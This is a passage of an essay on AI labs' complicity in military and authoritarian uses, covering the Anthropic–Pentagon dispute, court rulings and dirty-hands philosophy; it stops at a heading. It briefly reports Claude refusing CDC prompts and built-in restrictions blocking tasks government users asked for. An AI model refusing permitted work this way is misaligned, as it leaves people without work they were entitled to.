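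Ten years after the Sullivan Principles were introduced, Black South Africans still had no vote in national elections, and the country was under a state of emergency. So on 3 June 1987, Sullivan asked American companies to leave South Africa within nine months and called for a trade embargo. Some companies left, but many stayed.

Apartheid ended a few years later, and the country held its first election open to all races in 1994. By then South Africa had faced sanctions, a loss of foreign capital, mass resistance at home and the end of the Cold War, so nobody can say how much the companies contributed by staying or by leaving. Leaving didn't always deprive the government of much. When General Motors announced in 1986 that it was pulling out, it sold its business to local managers, who went on making cars.

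The case does show that a company can have a great deal of influence over its own workplaces and almost none over the government it deals with. A lab may likewise make its model more reliable and its own staff more careful without affecting which wars its customer fights. Sullivan's deadline also shows how someone can act on the fifth premise. He said publicly what would count as failure, set a date, and kept his word even though he had spent a decade on the code. Keeping his word was probably easier because he didn't own the companies.

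The comparison has limits. A lab could have much more leverage than Sullivan's signatories did, because an army may badly want the best available model, while the South African government did not need a desegregated canteen in a car factory. The United States is also a democracy whose voters can change its policies, which gives a supplier more reason to be patient. But a lab that provides software for choosing targets is closer to the harm than the main American companies in South Africa were, since they mostly sold ordinary goods there, and ten years would be a very long time to wait to find out whether staying involved helps.

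### The Rwandan refugee camps

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. When Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government in July, between 500,000 and 800,000 refugees crossed into Zaire around the town of Goma in four days. Almost 50,000 of them died in the first month, mostly of cholera and dysentery. Aid agencies rushed in and saved many lives.

The agencies soon found that the people who had organised the genocide were running the camps. Former officials controlled the distribution of food, exaggerated the number of refugees so they could sell the surplus, and threatened or killed people who wanted to go home. Soldiers and militiamen were preparing to invade Rwanda. The agencies were feeding all of them, along with hundreds of thousands of people who had killed nobody, many of them children.

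In November 1994 fifteen agencies jointly threatened to leave the Rwandan refugee camps in Zaire unless someone made them safe. Nobody did, but most of the agencies stayed. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) left that month because it would no longer help the killers keep control of the refugees, and the International Rescue Committee also withdrew. MSF's Belgian and Dutch sections stayed into 1995, thinking they could do more good by treating patients and pressing for reform. The UN refugee agency paid Zairean soldiers to police the camps, which reduced the violence but left the same men in charge. The camps lasted until late 1996, when Rwandan troops and their Zairean allies broke them up by force. Hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, and many others died as they fled further into Zaire.

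Lidén (2019), in *The Protection of Civilians and ethics of humanitarian governance*, describes the general choice behind such cases. People can work for realistic improvements inside a bad system and accept some complicity, or resist the system and accept that they will probably achieve less for now. In the camps, the agencies that stayed did not take control away from the killers, and those that left did not noticeably weaken them, because others kept supplying food and medicine.

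The agencies were better placed than an AI lab to judge their own case. They weren't making a profit, and they could count the patients they treated, whereas a lab has to guess how much harm it has prevented. Even so, sections of the same organisation, with the same principles and much the same information, reached opposite decisions. That is a reason not to assume that a safety researcher who stays at a lab with military contracts must have abandoned their principles, or that one who leaves only wants to avoid personal blame.

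In other respects the agencies had a harder choice than a lab does. A refugee with cholera could die within a day if the doctors left, and a supplier of office software has no comparable reason to stay. But the men who ran the camps had just committed genocide, so an agency could be far more certain that it was helping wrongdoers than Anthropic could be when it signed with the Pentagon.

The labs can learn the most from the agencies' joint threat to leave. It failed as Hirschman would predict, because the agencies were mainly asking someone else to send troops, and nobody had much reason to believe that all fifteen would abandon the refugees. The labs faced a smaller version of this problem in February 2026. Altman told the Pentagon that OpenAI wanted much the same limits as Anthropic, but he did not say that OpenAI would stay away if Anthropic had to leave, and the Pentagon soon reached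 an agreement with OpenAI.

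## Supplying a military with limits on use

Suppose Ruth lends Dan her car on condition that he doesn't use it for a robbery. If he robs a petrol station without the car, she has no part in it. If he uses the car, the condition shows that she didn't want to help, but also that she had considered the possibility. The condition doesn't cover drunk driving, because she only ruled out robbery.

When a lab sells to an army, a usage limit can remove the lab's contribution to the uses it bars, provided the army obeys it. The lab still contributes to whatever the army does within the limit.

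### How much a limit removes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army would cause 100 units of wrongful harm with a model, 20 of them through uses the lab has barred. If the army complies with the ban three-quarters of the time, the lab avoids complicity in 15 units but remains complicit in 85, only 5 of which come from breaches. The lab would then do better to reconsider what it permits than to police the ban. But if barred uses account for 80 of the 100 units, the same rate of compliance leaves the lab complicit in 40, half of them from breaches, so enforcement matters much more. Anthropic evidently thinks its two bans cover some of the gravest dangers, which gives it a strong reason to care about enforcement.

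A lab is less to blame for a military use that breaks the agreed limits than for one it allowed, because the military broke its word. But the lab has a weaker excuse if it accepted a limit knowing it could never check whether the military complied.

Suppliers find it very hard to check how a military uses their models on classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections against misuse in Anthropic's commercial service: Anthropic trains Claude to behave well, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and makes users accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and the usage policy is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic can't directly see what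 the Pentagon does with the model, and can't alter it or shut it down after delivery. It would probably learn of a breach only from an insider or a newspaper, and could then do little more than complain, sue or withhold its next model.

A lab can also train a model to refuse barred tasks, so that nobody has to watch the user. But models sometimes refuse the wrong things. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals judges in Anthropic's case noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An officer can't easily plan an operation around a model that may refuse a task halfway through, so an army has most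 reason to distrust the limits that a lab can enforce.

### The refusal

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these two bans for about two years without complaint, and during that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

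The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, continued to exchange draft wording by email.

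Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans. Common Dreams reported that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called the demand "a simple, commonsense request".

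Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic said the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either ban, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each ban. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought they might one day "prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to help the department improve their reliability, but it had not accepted.

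President Trump responded about an hour before the deadline by telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department completed the paperwork on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

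### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company challenged the label in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September.

| Question | San Francisco, Judge Lin | Washington, two judges to one |
|---|---|---|
| Which law was at issue? | Section 3252, on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
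| Was Anthropic a risk of the kind the law covers? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the government's orders? | Lin struck down one label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The judges upheld the other label |

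Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders. Lin said the military was free to choose another vendor. The label the appeals court upheld is enough to keep Claude out of the military's systems. But as long as Lin's ruling stands, civilian agencies may use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it for work unrelated to the military.

The laws also differ in whose conduct they cover. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly about its contract. The 2018 law covers tampering by any person, so the appeals judges didn't have to treat Anthropic as an adversary.

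The courts disagree about the government's motive. The district court relied partly on a memorandum in which Michael blamed the growing risk on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The appeals judges found that the department had acted because of the contract, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Neither court has to follow the other, so both findings can stand, at least for now.

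They also saw the technical risk differently. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like physical hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). This argument had more success in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reports. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

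The worry that AI models are black boxes applies to every frontier model, so it is a better reason to test them all than to exclude one company. The government can fairly reply that a company that openly wants its model to refuse certain tasks is more likely to train it to refuse them. But the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, and produced no evidence that these tests would miss such refusals.

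On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse expected in November that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court's decision will not settle whether Anthropic was morally right to insist on its bans.

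### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. It also announced red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two look the same as Anthropic's bans, but the contract's wording matters more than the announced list.

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. The contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can change its own policy, and, as Warren noted, no law forbids it from using such weapons in war. Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless of what the law allowed.

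The difference on surveillance is smaller. A few days after the deal, OpenAI and the department added wording that bars the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. That resolves much of Amodei's objection. It may not cover an analyst who searches for a foreign suspect and accidentally collects information on thousands of Americans, a danger Anthropic had raised in the negotiations.

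OpenAI may have the advantage in enforcement. It says that it runs its models only in the cloud, controls its own safety software and keeps security-cleared staff involved. If those arrangements work as described, it has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. Keeping the model in the cloud prevents it from flying a drone that has lost its connection, but it could still choose targets for one that is connected.

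The public knows little about Google's terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". Google may have negotiated private limits, but outsiders can't hold the company to limits they haven't seen.

The most important differences are whether a ban covers lawful acts and whether the lab can tell when the customer breaks it. Anthropic's terms were stronger on the first, and OpenAI's appear to be stronger on the second.

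### Whether a supplier may say no to an elected government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes the same complaint more carefully. According to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luckey asks whether elected leaders or "corporate executives" should regulate the military. Luckey points out that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the ban is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions.

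Some evidence supports this worry. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, since an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

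Wiblin accepts that a government may reasonably prefer suppliers who are easier to work with, and that this could justify ending the contract. But people who say they believe in democracy might mean that elected leaders should control the army or that a company must do whatever those leaders ask, and he thinks Luckey confuses the two. Wiblin considers the second idea closer to how China or North Korea works. In a democracy, people can decline to work on projects they oppose without the state crushing them for it.

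He adds that under its existing contract Anthropic couldn't have cut the military off suddenly, and that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. He also suggests that a prudent defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use as wanted the military to use the tools however it likes.

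The poll is the weakest of these points, because Luckey's complaint is about who holds office, and voters didn't elect Anthropic even if they like its policies. Wiblin's main reply is convincing against Hegseth's threats and Trump's ban, which went far beyond choosing another supplier. It is less complete as a defence of usage limits, because a company that sells with conditions keeps some influence over how soldiers use the product, whereas one that refuses to sell leaves the army free to look elsewhere.

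That concern is weaker in Anthropic's case because the department had agreed to the conditions and could leave. Leaving was harder while Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks, and a sole supplier's conditions work a little like a veto. The remedy is to hire more suppliers, as the Pentagon did. Congress could also settle both questions by law, which would be more democratic than leaving them to Hegseth or Amodei.

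### Whether two bans are enough

Other critics think Anthropic asked for too little. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and other specialists in international law, politics, engineering and ethics credit the company with stricter limits than its competitors have. They note that the weapons ban fits a principle behind a decade of United Nations talks, that humans should keep some control over the use of force. But they call the limits "quite minimal". They presume that a ban on mass surveillance of Americans still permits mass surveillance of everyone else. The weapons ban might also permit systems that recommend targets to a human, even if that person has too little time or information to judge the recommendation properly.

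The court record and Amodei's own statement largely support these claims. Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work and calls partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy.

This charge matters more for complicity than the democratic objection does. The worst wrongs that people have suspected Claude of playing a part in, such as the strike on the Minab school, could happen without anyone breaking either ban. A human can approve every target and still kill children because a map is out of date. Keeping a human in charge may make a machine's mistake less likely to kill someone, but if the human approves the mistake, the lab has still contributed to the harm.

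After an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's part in an operation, apparently the Maduro raid, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. Because the company did more than stay silent about a permitted use, it can't describe itself as an unwilling supplier whose customer went too far if the operation was wrong.

Anthropic's best defence is that it set limits where it knew something the Pentagon didn't. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposals came from understanding how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. A lab does know more than a general about when its model fails, but it probably knows less about whether a particular airfield is a legitimate target.

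That defence fits the weapons ban, but it also suggests that the ban isn't enough. If a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the company should also worry about how often tired officers accept its suggestions. The defence also can't explain why only Americans get protection from mass surveillance. Amodei's concern for democracy partly explains this, because a government that watches its own voters can use what it learns to stay in power. But a family in Jordan has just as much reason to want its messages kept private.

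### The Catholic scholars' brief

Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) supported Anthropic in the Washington case but endorsed only its stand on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The fourteen scholars wrote that they had no "general partiality to Anthropic as a company" and held different views about where AI development should go.

The brief's case against mass surveillance begins with human dignity. Private communication serves relationships between people, and a government that treats those relationships as sources of data treats people as objects. Its second argument rests on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that the smallest, most local body able to handle a decision should make it. Mass surveillance gives a remote authority the power to judge people whose lives it doesn't understand. The brief concerns domestic surveillance, but the argument from dignity would also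 apply to foreigners, so it supports a broader ban than the one Anthropic asked for.

The scholars go further than Anthropic on weapons. Catholic just war doctrine requires a human to judge whether an attack is proportionate and spares civilians. The scholars regard these as practical judgments, "not mere pattern matching", so they conclude that a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight can never meet the doctrine's conditions. They would oppose such weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

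The scholars also agree with Amodei that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. They contrast these models with the driverless cars of Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But that comparison supports Amodei's reason better than theirs. If autonomous weapons one day killed a tenth as many civilians as soldiers do, Anthropic's practical objection would largely disappear, but the scholars would still object.

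It is hard to accept that a commander should choose a method that kills more civilians so that a human makes each decision. The scholars who favor an absolute ban could answer that this comparison leaves out other harms. Autonomous weapons could speed up war until nobody has time to stop it, and could make it unclear who is responsible for a massacre. These dangers are serious, but they depend on how armies would use the weapons, so they support a very strong presumption against autonomous weapons more than an absolute ban.

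If Anthropic limits a use because AI is too unreliable for it, the company should say what evidence would lead it to lift the limit. Otherwise it may lower its standard when an important customer is impatient. Amodei's offer of joint research was a start, but he didn't say how reliable the AI would need to be.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a lab could refuse the Pentagon, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer. It told the court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent.

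Michael's email suggests that Anthropic still had some leverage in March, because the department kept seeking a deal after publicly punishing the company. Officials also wanted its next model. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. A lab with a model that no competitor can match may keep some influence after losing a contract, though outsiders don't know whether the agency accepted any limits in return.

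The refusal may also have helped OpenAI get its red lines, if officials wanted to show that they could reach an agreement with somebody. But the punishment frightened other suppliers. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without warning or a hearing. A smaller company that saw what happened to Anthropic might well decide never to ask for limits.

Anthropic's bans also ended with its contract. By leaving, the company avoided contributing to any surveillance or autonomous killing the military might later carry out. But the people the bans were meant to protect now depend on whatever limits OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers have kept.

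## Dirty hands: doing wrong in order to do right

A lab that bars two uses of its model still permits many others, and some of those may wrong somebody. Its leaders can admit this and still think they were right to sign the contract. If they are correct on both counts, the lab has dirty hands, which means it has done something wrong that was, all things considered, the right thing to do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, and those who think it is have mostly written about politicians.

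### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

The modern debate began with *Political Action* (1973) by the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. One of the two politicians he describes is a candidate who can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local fixer who delivers votes. The deal involves contracts to build schools over the next four years. The candidate has good reasons to refuse. Some of his supporters back him because they think he doesn't make such deals, and he may suspect that he wants the office more than the reforms he has promised. Walzer still hopes he will accept, if enough depends on the election. He wants a man with scruples to make the deal, because someone without them would make such deals too easily.

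The other politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and finds it in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader, who probably knows the location of bombs that are hidden in apartment buildings around the city and will go off within 24 hours. He believes that torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order.

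Walzer thinks both men may do the right thing and still be guilty, not merely feel guilty. The leader who orders torture has committed what Walzer calls a moral crime, because the prisoner did not deserve to be tortured, whatever he had done. The leader therefore differs from St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who is sad to kill in a just war but, in Augustine's view, has done nothing wrong. For Walzer, a good leader admits his guilt, while a man who was "a politician and nothing else" would pretend that his hands were clean.

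In 1973 Walzer thought that it was often right for politicians to get their hands dirty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that he later became much stricter, and allowed it only when a whole community faced something like destruction. A lab would find it hard to meet the later standard unless it could show that losing the AI race would be a disaster on that scale. A lab that takes an autocrat's money to stay at the frontier, where it hopes to make AI safer, is more like the politician who deals with the ward boss, because both make an unsavoury deal to gain the power to do good.

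### Whether a right act can leave a wrong behind

Some critics think the idea of dirty hands contradicts itself. The philosopher Kai Nielsen calls it a "conceptual confusion", because a leader who chooses the lesser of two evils has done what he should and so isn't guilty, even if he feels guilty.

In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) replies that one judgment is about what the leader ought to do, all things considered, and the other is about whether he wrongs somebody by doing it. An act that is pro tanto wrong can be permissible, or even required, and still wrong its victim. Some of Walzer's admirers may feel that this view loses what made his paradox disturbing, but it is consistent, and a critic of the labs does not need a stronger claim.

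Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, object that the leader has nothing to feel guilty about if torture produced the best outcome. Some treat moral rules as summaries of past calculations, which people may set aside when a new calculation gives a different answer. Others think guilt is useful because it makes people slower to break good rules. Walzer replies that we don't defend breaking a rule as if we had only updated an estimate. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he offers a justification but also admits to being cruel. And guilt probably won't stay useful for long if people believe its usefulness is the only reason to feel it.

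These replies describe how people think, and a consequentialist can answer that people are mistaken. Eggert's argument is more direct. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a track where it kills one. Saving the five justifies her act, but that good has nothing to do with the one person's right not to be killed, so it cannot cancel that right. Eggert thinks the bystander may owe an apology and some effort to make amends.

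A consequentialist can grant that the death is a terrible loss and still deny that the bystander wronged anyone. Eggert says only that such a view "would be missing something", which will not persuade many consequentialists. A smaller case may be more persuasive. If a woman breaks into a closed pharmacy to get medicine for a dying stranger, she is surely right to do it, but most people think somebody should pay the pharmacist. A consequentialist can say that paying is good policy because it keeps pharmacies in business, but the simpler explanation is that the pharmacist is owed the money.

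Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by defining rights very narrowly, so that the pharmacist never had a right against people who break in to save a life. Eggert objects that we could then no longer use rights to decide what to do, because we would have to know what was justified before we knew what rights people had. It would also be hard to explain why the pharmacist should get anything.

Absolutists deny that the act was right. If nobody may ever torture, the leader must refuse even if the bombs will go off, and if he gives the order he is simply guilty. Walzer thinks absolutists refuse to consider what a real catastrophe would be like. They can reply that his example isn't very realistic. The philosopher Henry Shue once allowed that torture might be permissible in an extreme case, but later dismissed the hidden-bomb stories as "dreamland".

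Absolutism is most plausible for acts such as torture and murder, and few people would count selling software or shares among them. Selling a system built for a strike the company knows to be unlawful might be an exception. For most of the labs' dealings, the consequentialist denial is more tempting, since it lets an executive conclude that a deal was worth it and that nobody has reason to complain.

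### The lab's own wrong

Walzer's politicians commit the wrong themselves, whereas an accomplice contributes to someone else's. A person can do either without the other. If Ruth lends Dan her car for a share of the money from his robbery, she is complicit, but her hands aren't dirty in Walzer's sense because she isn't acting for a greater good. If a lab breaks a promise to pause because it thinks a careless rival would otherwise overtake it, the lab has dirty hands, provided its reason was good enough to justify breaking the promise, but it isn't complicit, because it isn't contributing to anyone else's wrong.

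A lab can face the problems of complicity and dirty hands at once. Suppose it supplies a model to an army, expecting the model to save many lives but also to contribute to some unlawful strikes. The strikes are the army's wrongs, but the lab chose to supply the model for the sake of a greater good. Lepora and Goodin think contributing can be the lesser evil here, though the accomplice is still pro tanto to blame.

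The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein would describe this differently. She says the aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps had "spattered hands" rather than dirty ones, because they intended no harm and other people turned their help to bad ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that "dirty hands" is the wrong name for such cases. The distinction is useful because the family of someone killed in a strike has a stronger complaint against the air force than against its software supplier. But the milder term fits a lab less well than it fits the agencies. The militias exploited food meant for refugees, while an army that plans attacks with a model under a contract to "improve military advantage" is using it roughly as agreed.

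One of Walzer's examples fits the labs' military work unusually well. Some firing squads load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that none of the men knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the trick harmlessly spares them some distress. But suppose one man believes that the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for some overriding political reason. Walzer says that if this man is comforted by the thought that his rifle may have held a blank, he can't have taken the prisoner's innocence seriously.

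A lab whose model runs on classified networks is in much the same position. Amodei may well have been telling the truth when he said he didn't know about the school strike in Iran, and the secrecy is not his doing. But the company knew when it signed that it might never find out, so not knowing should be little comfort to anyone there who thinks the strike was wrong.

### Whether a company has a mandate

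Walzer argues that we single out politicians, though other ambitious people also "hustle, lie, intrigue", because politicians claim to act in our name, rule over us, and use violence against foreigners and against us. In a democracy we also choose them and can vote them out. A lab's executives act for shareholders and, they say, for the public, but the public doesn't elect them. OpenAI's mission, for example, mentions "all of humanity".

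Walzer accepts that people can get dirty hands in private life, without a mandate, and the woman who broke into the pharmacy held no office. But a mandate imposes a duty. Walzer's candidate committed himself to trying to win when he ran for office, so he can't keep his hands clean at his supporters' expense. Walzer thinks the rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things. Anthropic had that right too. It would have betrayed no voters by staying off classified networks or turning MGX away, so it can't say that the duties of public office left it no choice.

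A mandate also gives somebody the power to punish the politician who holds it. But it does not come from his victims. The rebel whom Walzer's leader tortures never voted for him, and no child in Minab had a say in who became president of the United States. It is doubtful that even voters authorise their leaders to wrong people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a client who hires a debt collector, which does not imply consent to torturing the debtor. The politician's position is therefore weaker than it looks, and he differs from a chief executive mainly in accountability.

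A lab could try to justify a military contract by appealing to the government's democratic mandate, since the president answers to voters and the lab only supplies what he asks for. That argument works for the decision to fight, but no voter required the lab to help. The lab can't make the same argument for Gulf investment, because no electorate asked Anthropic to sell shares to Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government has no democratic mandate.

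Shareholders are a poor substitute. They can agree to risk their own money, but not to a wrong on somebody else's behalf. They also have little power to punish Anthropic's leadership, since the founders control most votes. The independent trust that elects most of the board is more promising, because its members could in principle hold the company to account by choosing directors who would say no. But the public did not choose the trust's members.

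Congress could give the labs something like a real mandate by deciding which military uses they may support and which foreign governments may own parts of them, and by requiring them to report what they have done. This would also take some decisions away from the labs. Without such a mandate, a lab is more like the woman at the pharmacy than like Walzer's leader, because it acted on its own judgment. Even if it was right, it should expect other people to ask for an explanation and compensation.

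### What the lab would owe

A moral remainder is the guilt, debt or duty of repair that remains after a justified wrong. Much of the philosophical writing has been about the guilt. The sociologist Max Weber admired politicians who do terrible things with a heavy heart, but Walzer distrusts these "suffering servants", because such a man "himself fixes the price he pays". *Dirty Hands and Suffering* (Tillyris, 2019) argues that a good politician need not suffer, as long as he recognises the moral costs of what he does. A company can't feel guilt, and outsiders can't check whether its chief executive does, so it is easier to judge the company's conduct.

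Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, complains that philosophers have focused on the person with dirty hands and neglected the victims. Her example is a bombing in the Northern Irish village of Claudy in July 1972, which killed nine people, three of them children. Police suspected a Catholic priest, James Chesney. A British minister, a cardinal and the head of the police arranged for him to move quietly to the Republic of Ireland, and nobody questioned him. Arresting a priest might have worsened the violence, which killed nearly 500 people that year. An official report revealed the arrangement in 2010, by which time all four men were dead.

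The government then said it was "profoundly sorry" that Chesney had not been properly investigated. Nick doubts that this was an apology, because the government didn't clearly accept responsibility for the minister's part in the cover-up. It also didn't offer to reopen the investigation or negotiate compensation with the families. The families got money only after a long legal fight, in a confidential settlement with no admissions.

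A lab could easily repeat these mistakes. If it learned that its model had helped cause a wrongful strike, it would need to say what the model did and acknowledge that the people harmed had been wronged. Secrecy might justify a delay, but Nick argues that officials wrong the victims again if they stay silent after the reason for secrecy has passed. The lab should therefore press the government to release the facts as soon as that is safe, rather than wait for a newspaper to find them.

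Repair would usually mean compensation, since nobody can give back a life. Nick thinks the people who did the wrong should work out the form of repair with the victims, and that an institution should pay when the responsible officials have gone. She also finds it plausible that those who benefited should contribute, which for a lab would include the shareholders. A lab that was one of many contributors to the wrong would owe only part of the total, and the government would owe much more.

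One objection is that a leader who had no innocent option owes nothing. Nick replies that a person can owe something without being to blame. A pedestrian who stumbles and knocks somebody over should be the first to help him up, even though she couldn't avoid falling. The objection is also weaker for a lab, which usually had the innocent option of declining the contract.

Walzer also wants the wrongdoer to suffer a penalty, but sees that there is rarely anyone to impose it. A German case came close to what he wants. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he thought an 11-year-old boy might still be alive. The kidnapper told them where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner and gave him a light penalty, and in 2011 the kidnapper won compensation from the state. The payment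 outraged many Germans, but the courts had treated Daschner's act as both understandable and wrong.

A lab should at least lose more than it gained. Anthropic's offer to supply Claude at nominal cost during the Iran war would have removed most of the profit, but it was a way to continue the work and would have repaired nothing. A loss that the company can comfortably bear every year also becomes a fee for doing wrong. Eggert calls dirty hands "an emergency measure", and says that anyone who resorts to it should try to change the circumstances that made it necessary. She mentions Carne Ross, a British diplomat who resigned over the Iraq War because his job required moral sacrifices so often that they had become normal.

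### "Not thrilled"

In his 2025 memo about Gulf money, as The Decoder reports, Amodei wrote of the prospect that bad people would profit from Anthropic's success, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." The remark was more honest than pretending that the company's hands were clean, but he was writing to his staff, and the public found out only through a leak. Calling the problem a "downside" also treats it as something to weigh against the benefits, without implying that anyone else, such as a jailed Emirati dissident, has a complaint. In the published lines, Amodei offers such people nothing, and Anthropic gained money from the investment.

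Amodei's best defence is that the investment wronged nobody. A choice can be unpleasant without dirtying anyone's hands, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a politician who has to give a ministry to a coalition partner when a trusted colleague is better qualified. She may regret it, but she has done nothing immoral. If selling a small passive stake to Abu Dhabi is like that, "not thrilled" is about the right reaction, and a public show of remorse would be silly. But if Christensen is right that a dissident can reasonably feel insulted when a company welcomes her government's money, the remark is far too weak.

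Amodei can apologise when he thinks he has wronged someone. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 he apologised for another leaked memo, in which he had called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its supporters "Twitter morons". That apology was easier to make because it didn't require him to return any money.

Anthropic also gave up a lot by refusing to do something it thought wrong, since it lost the Pentagon's business as a result. But that sacrifice can't make up for a wrong the company chose to do elsewhere.

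If Anthropic wronged someone by taking the money, it could begin to make amends by disclosing Abu Dhabi's stake in every paper it publishes on authoritarian AI. It could also ask Emirati exiles what would help the people their government has jailed or spied on, and let someone outside the company decide how much to give. MGX might object, and outsiders would then learn how much influence its investment had bought.

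## The conditions that justify or excuse a contribution

A lab that admits its deal wronged somebody still has to justify the deal. Lepora and Goodin argue in *On complicity and compromise* that contributing to a wrong may be right if it is "the only way to achieve some greater good". On this view, the good must outweigh the harm, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it. Because contracts and investments last for years and may not go as planned, a lab also needs a real chance of success, safeguards against the worst uses, and exit terms set in advance.

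### Five conditions

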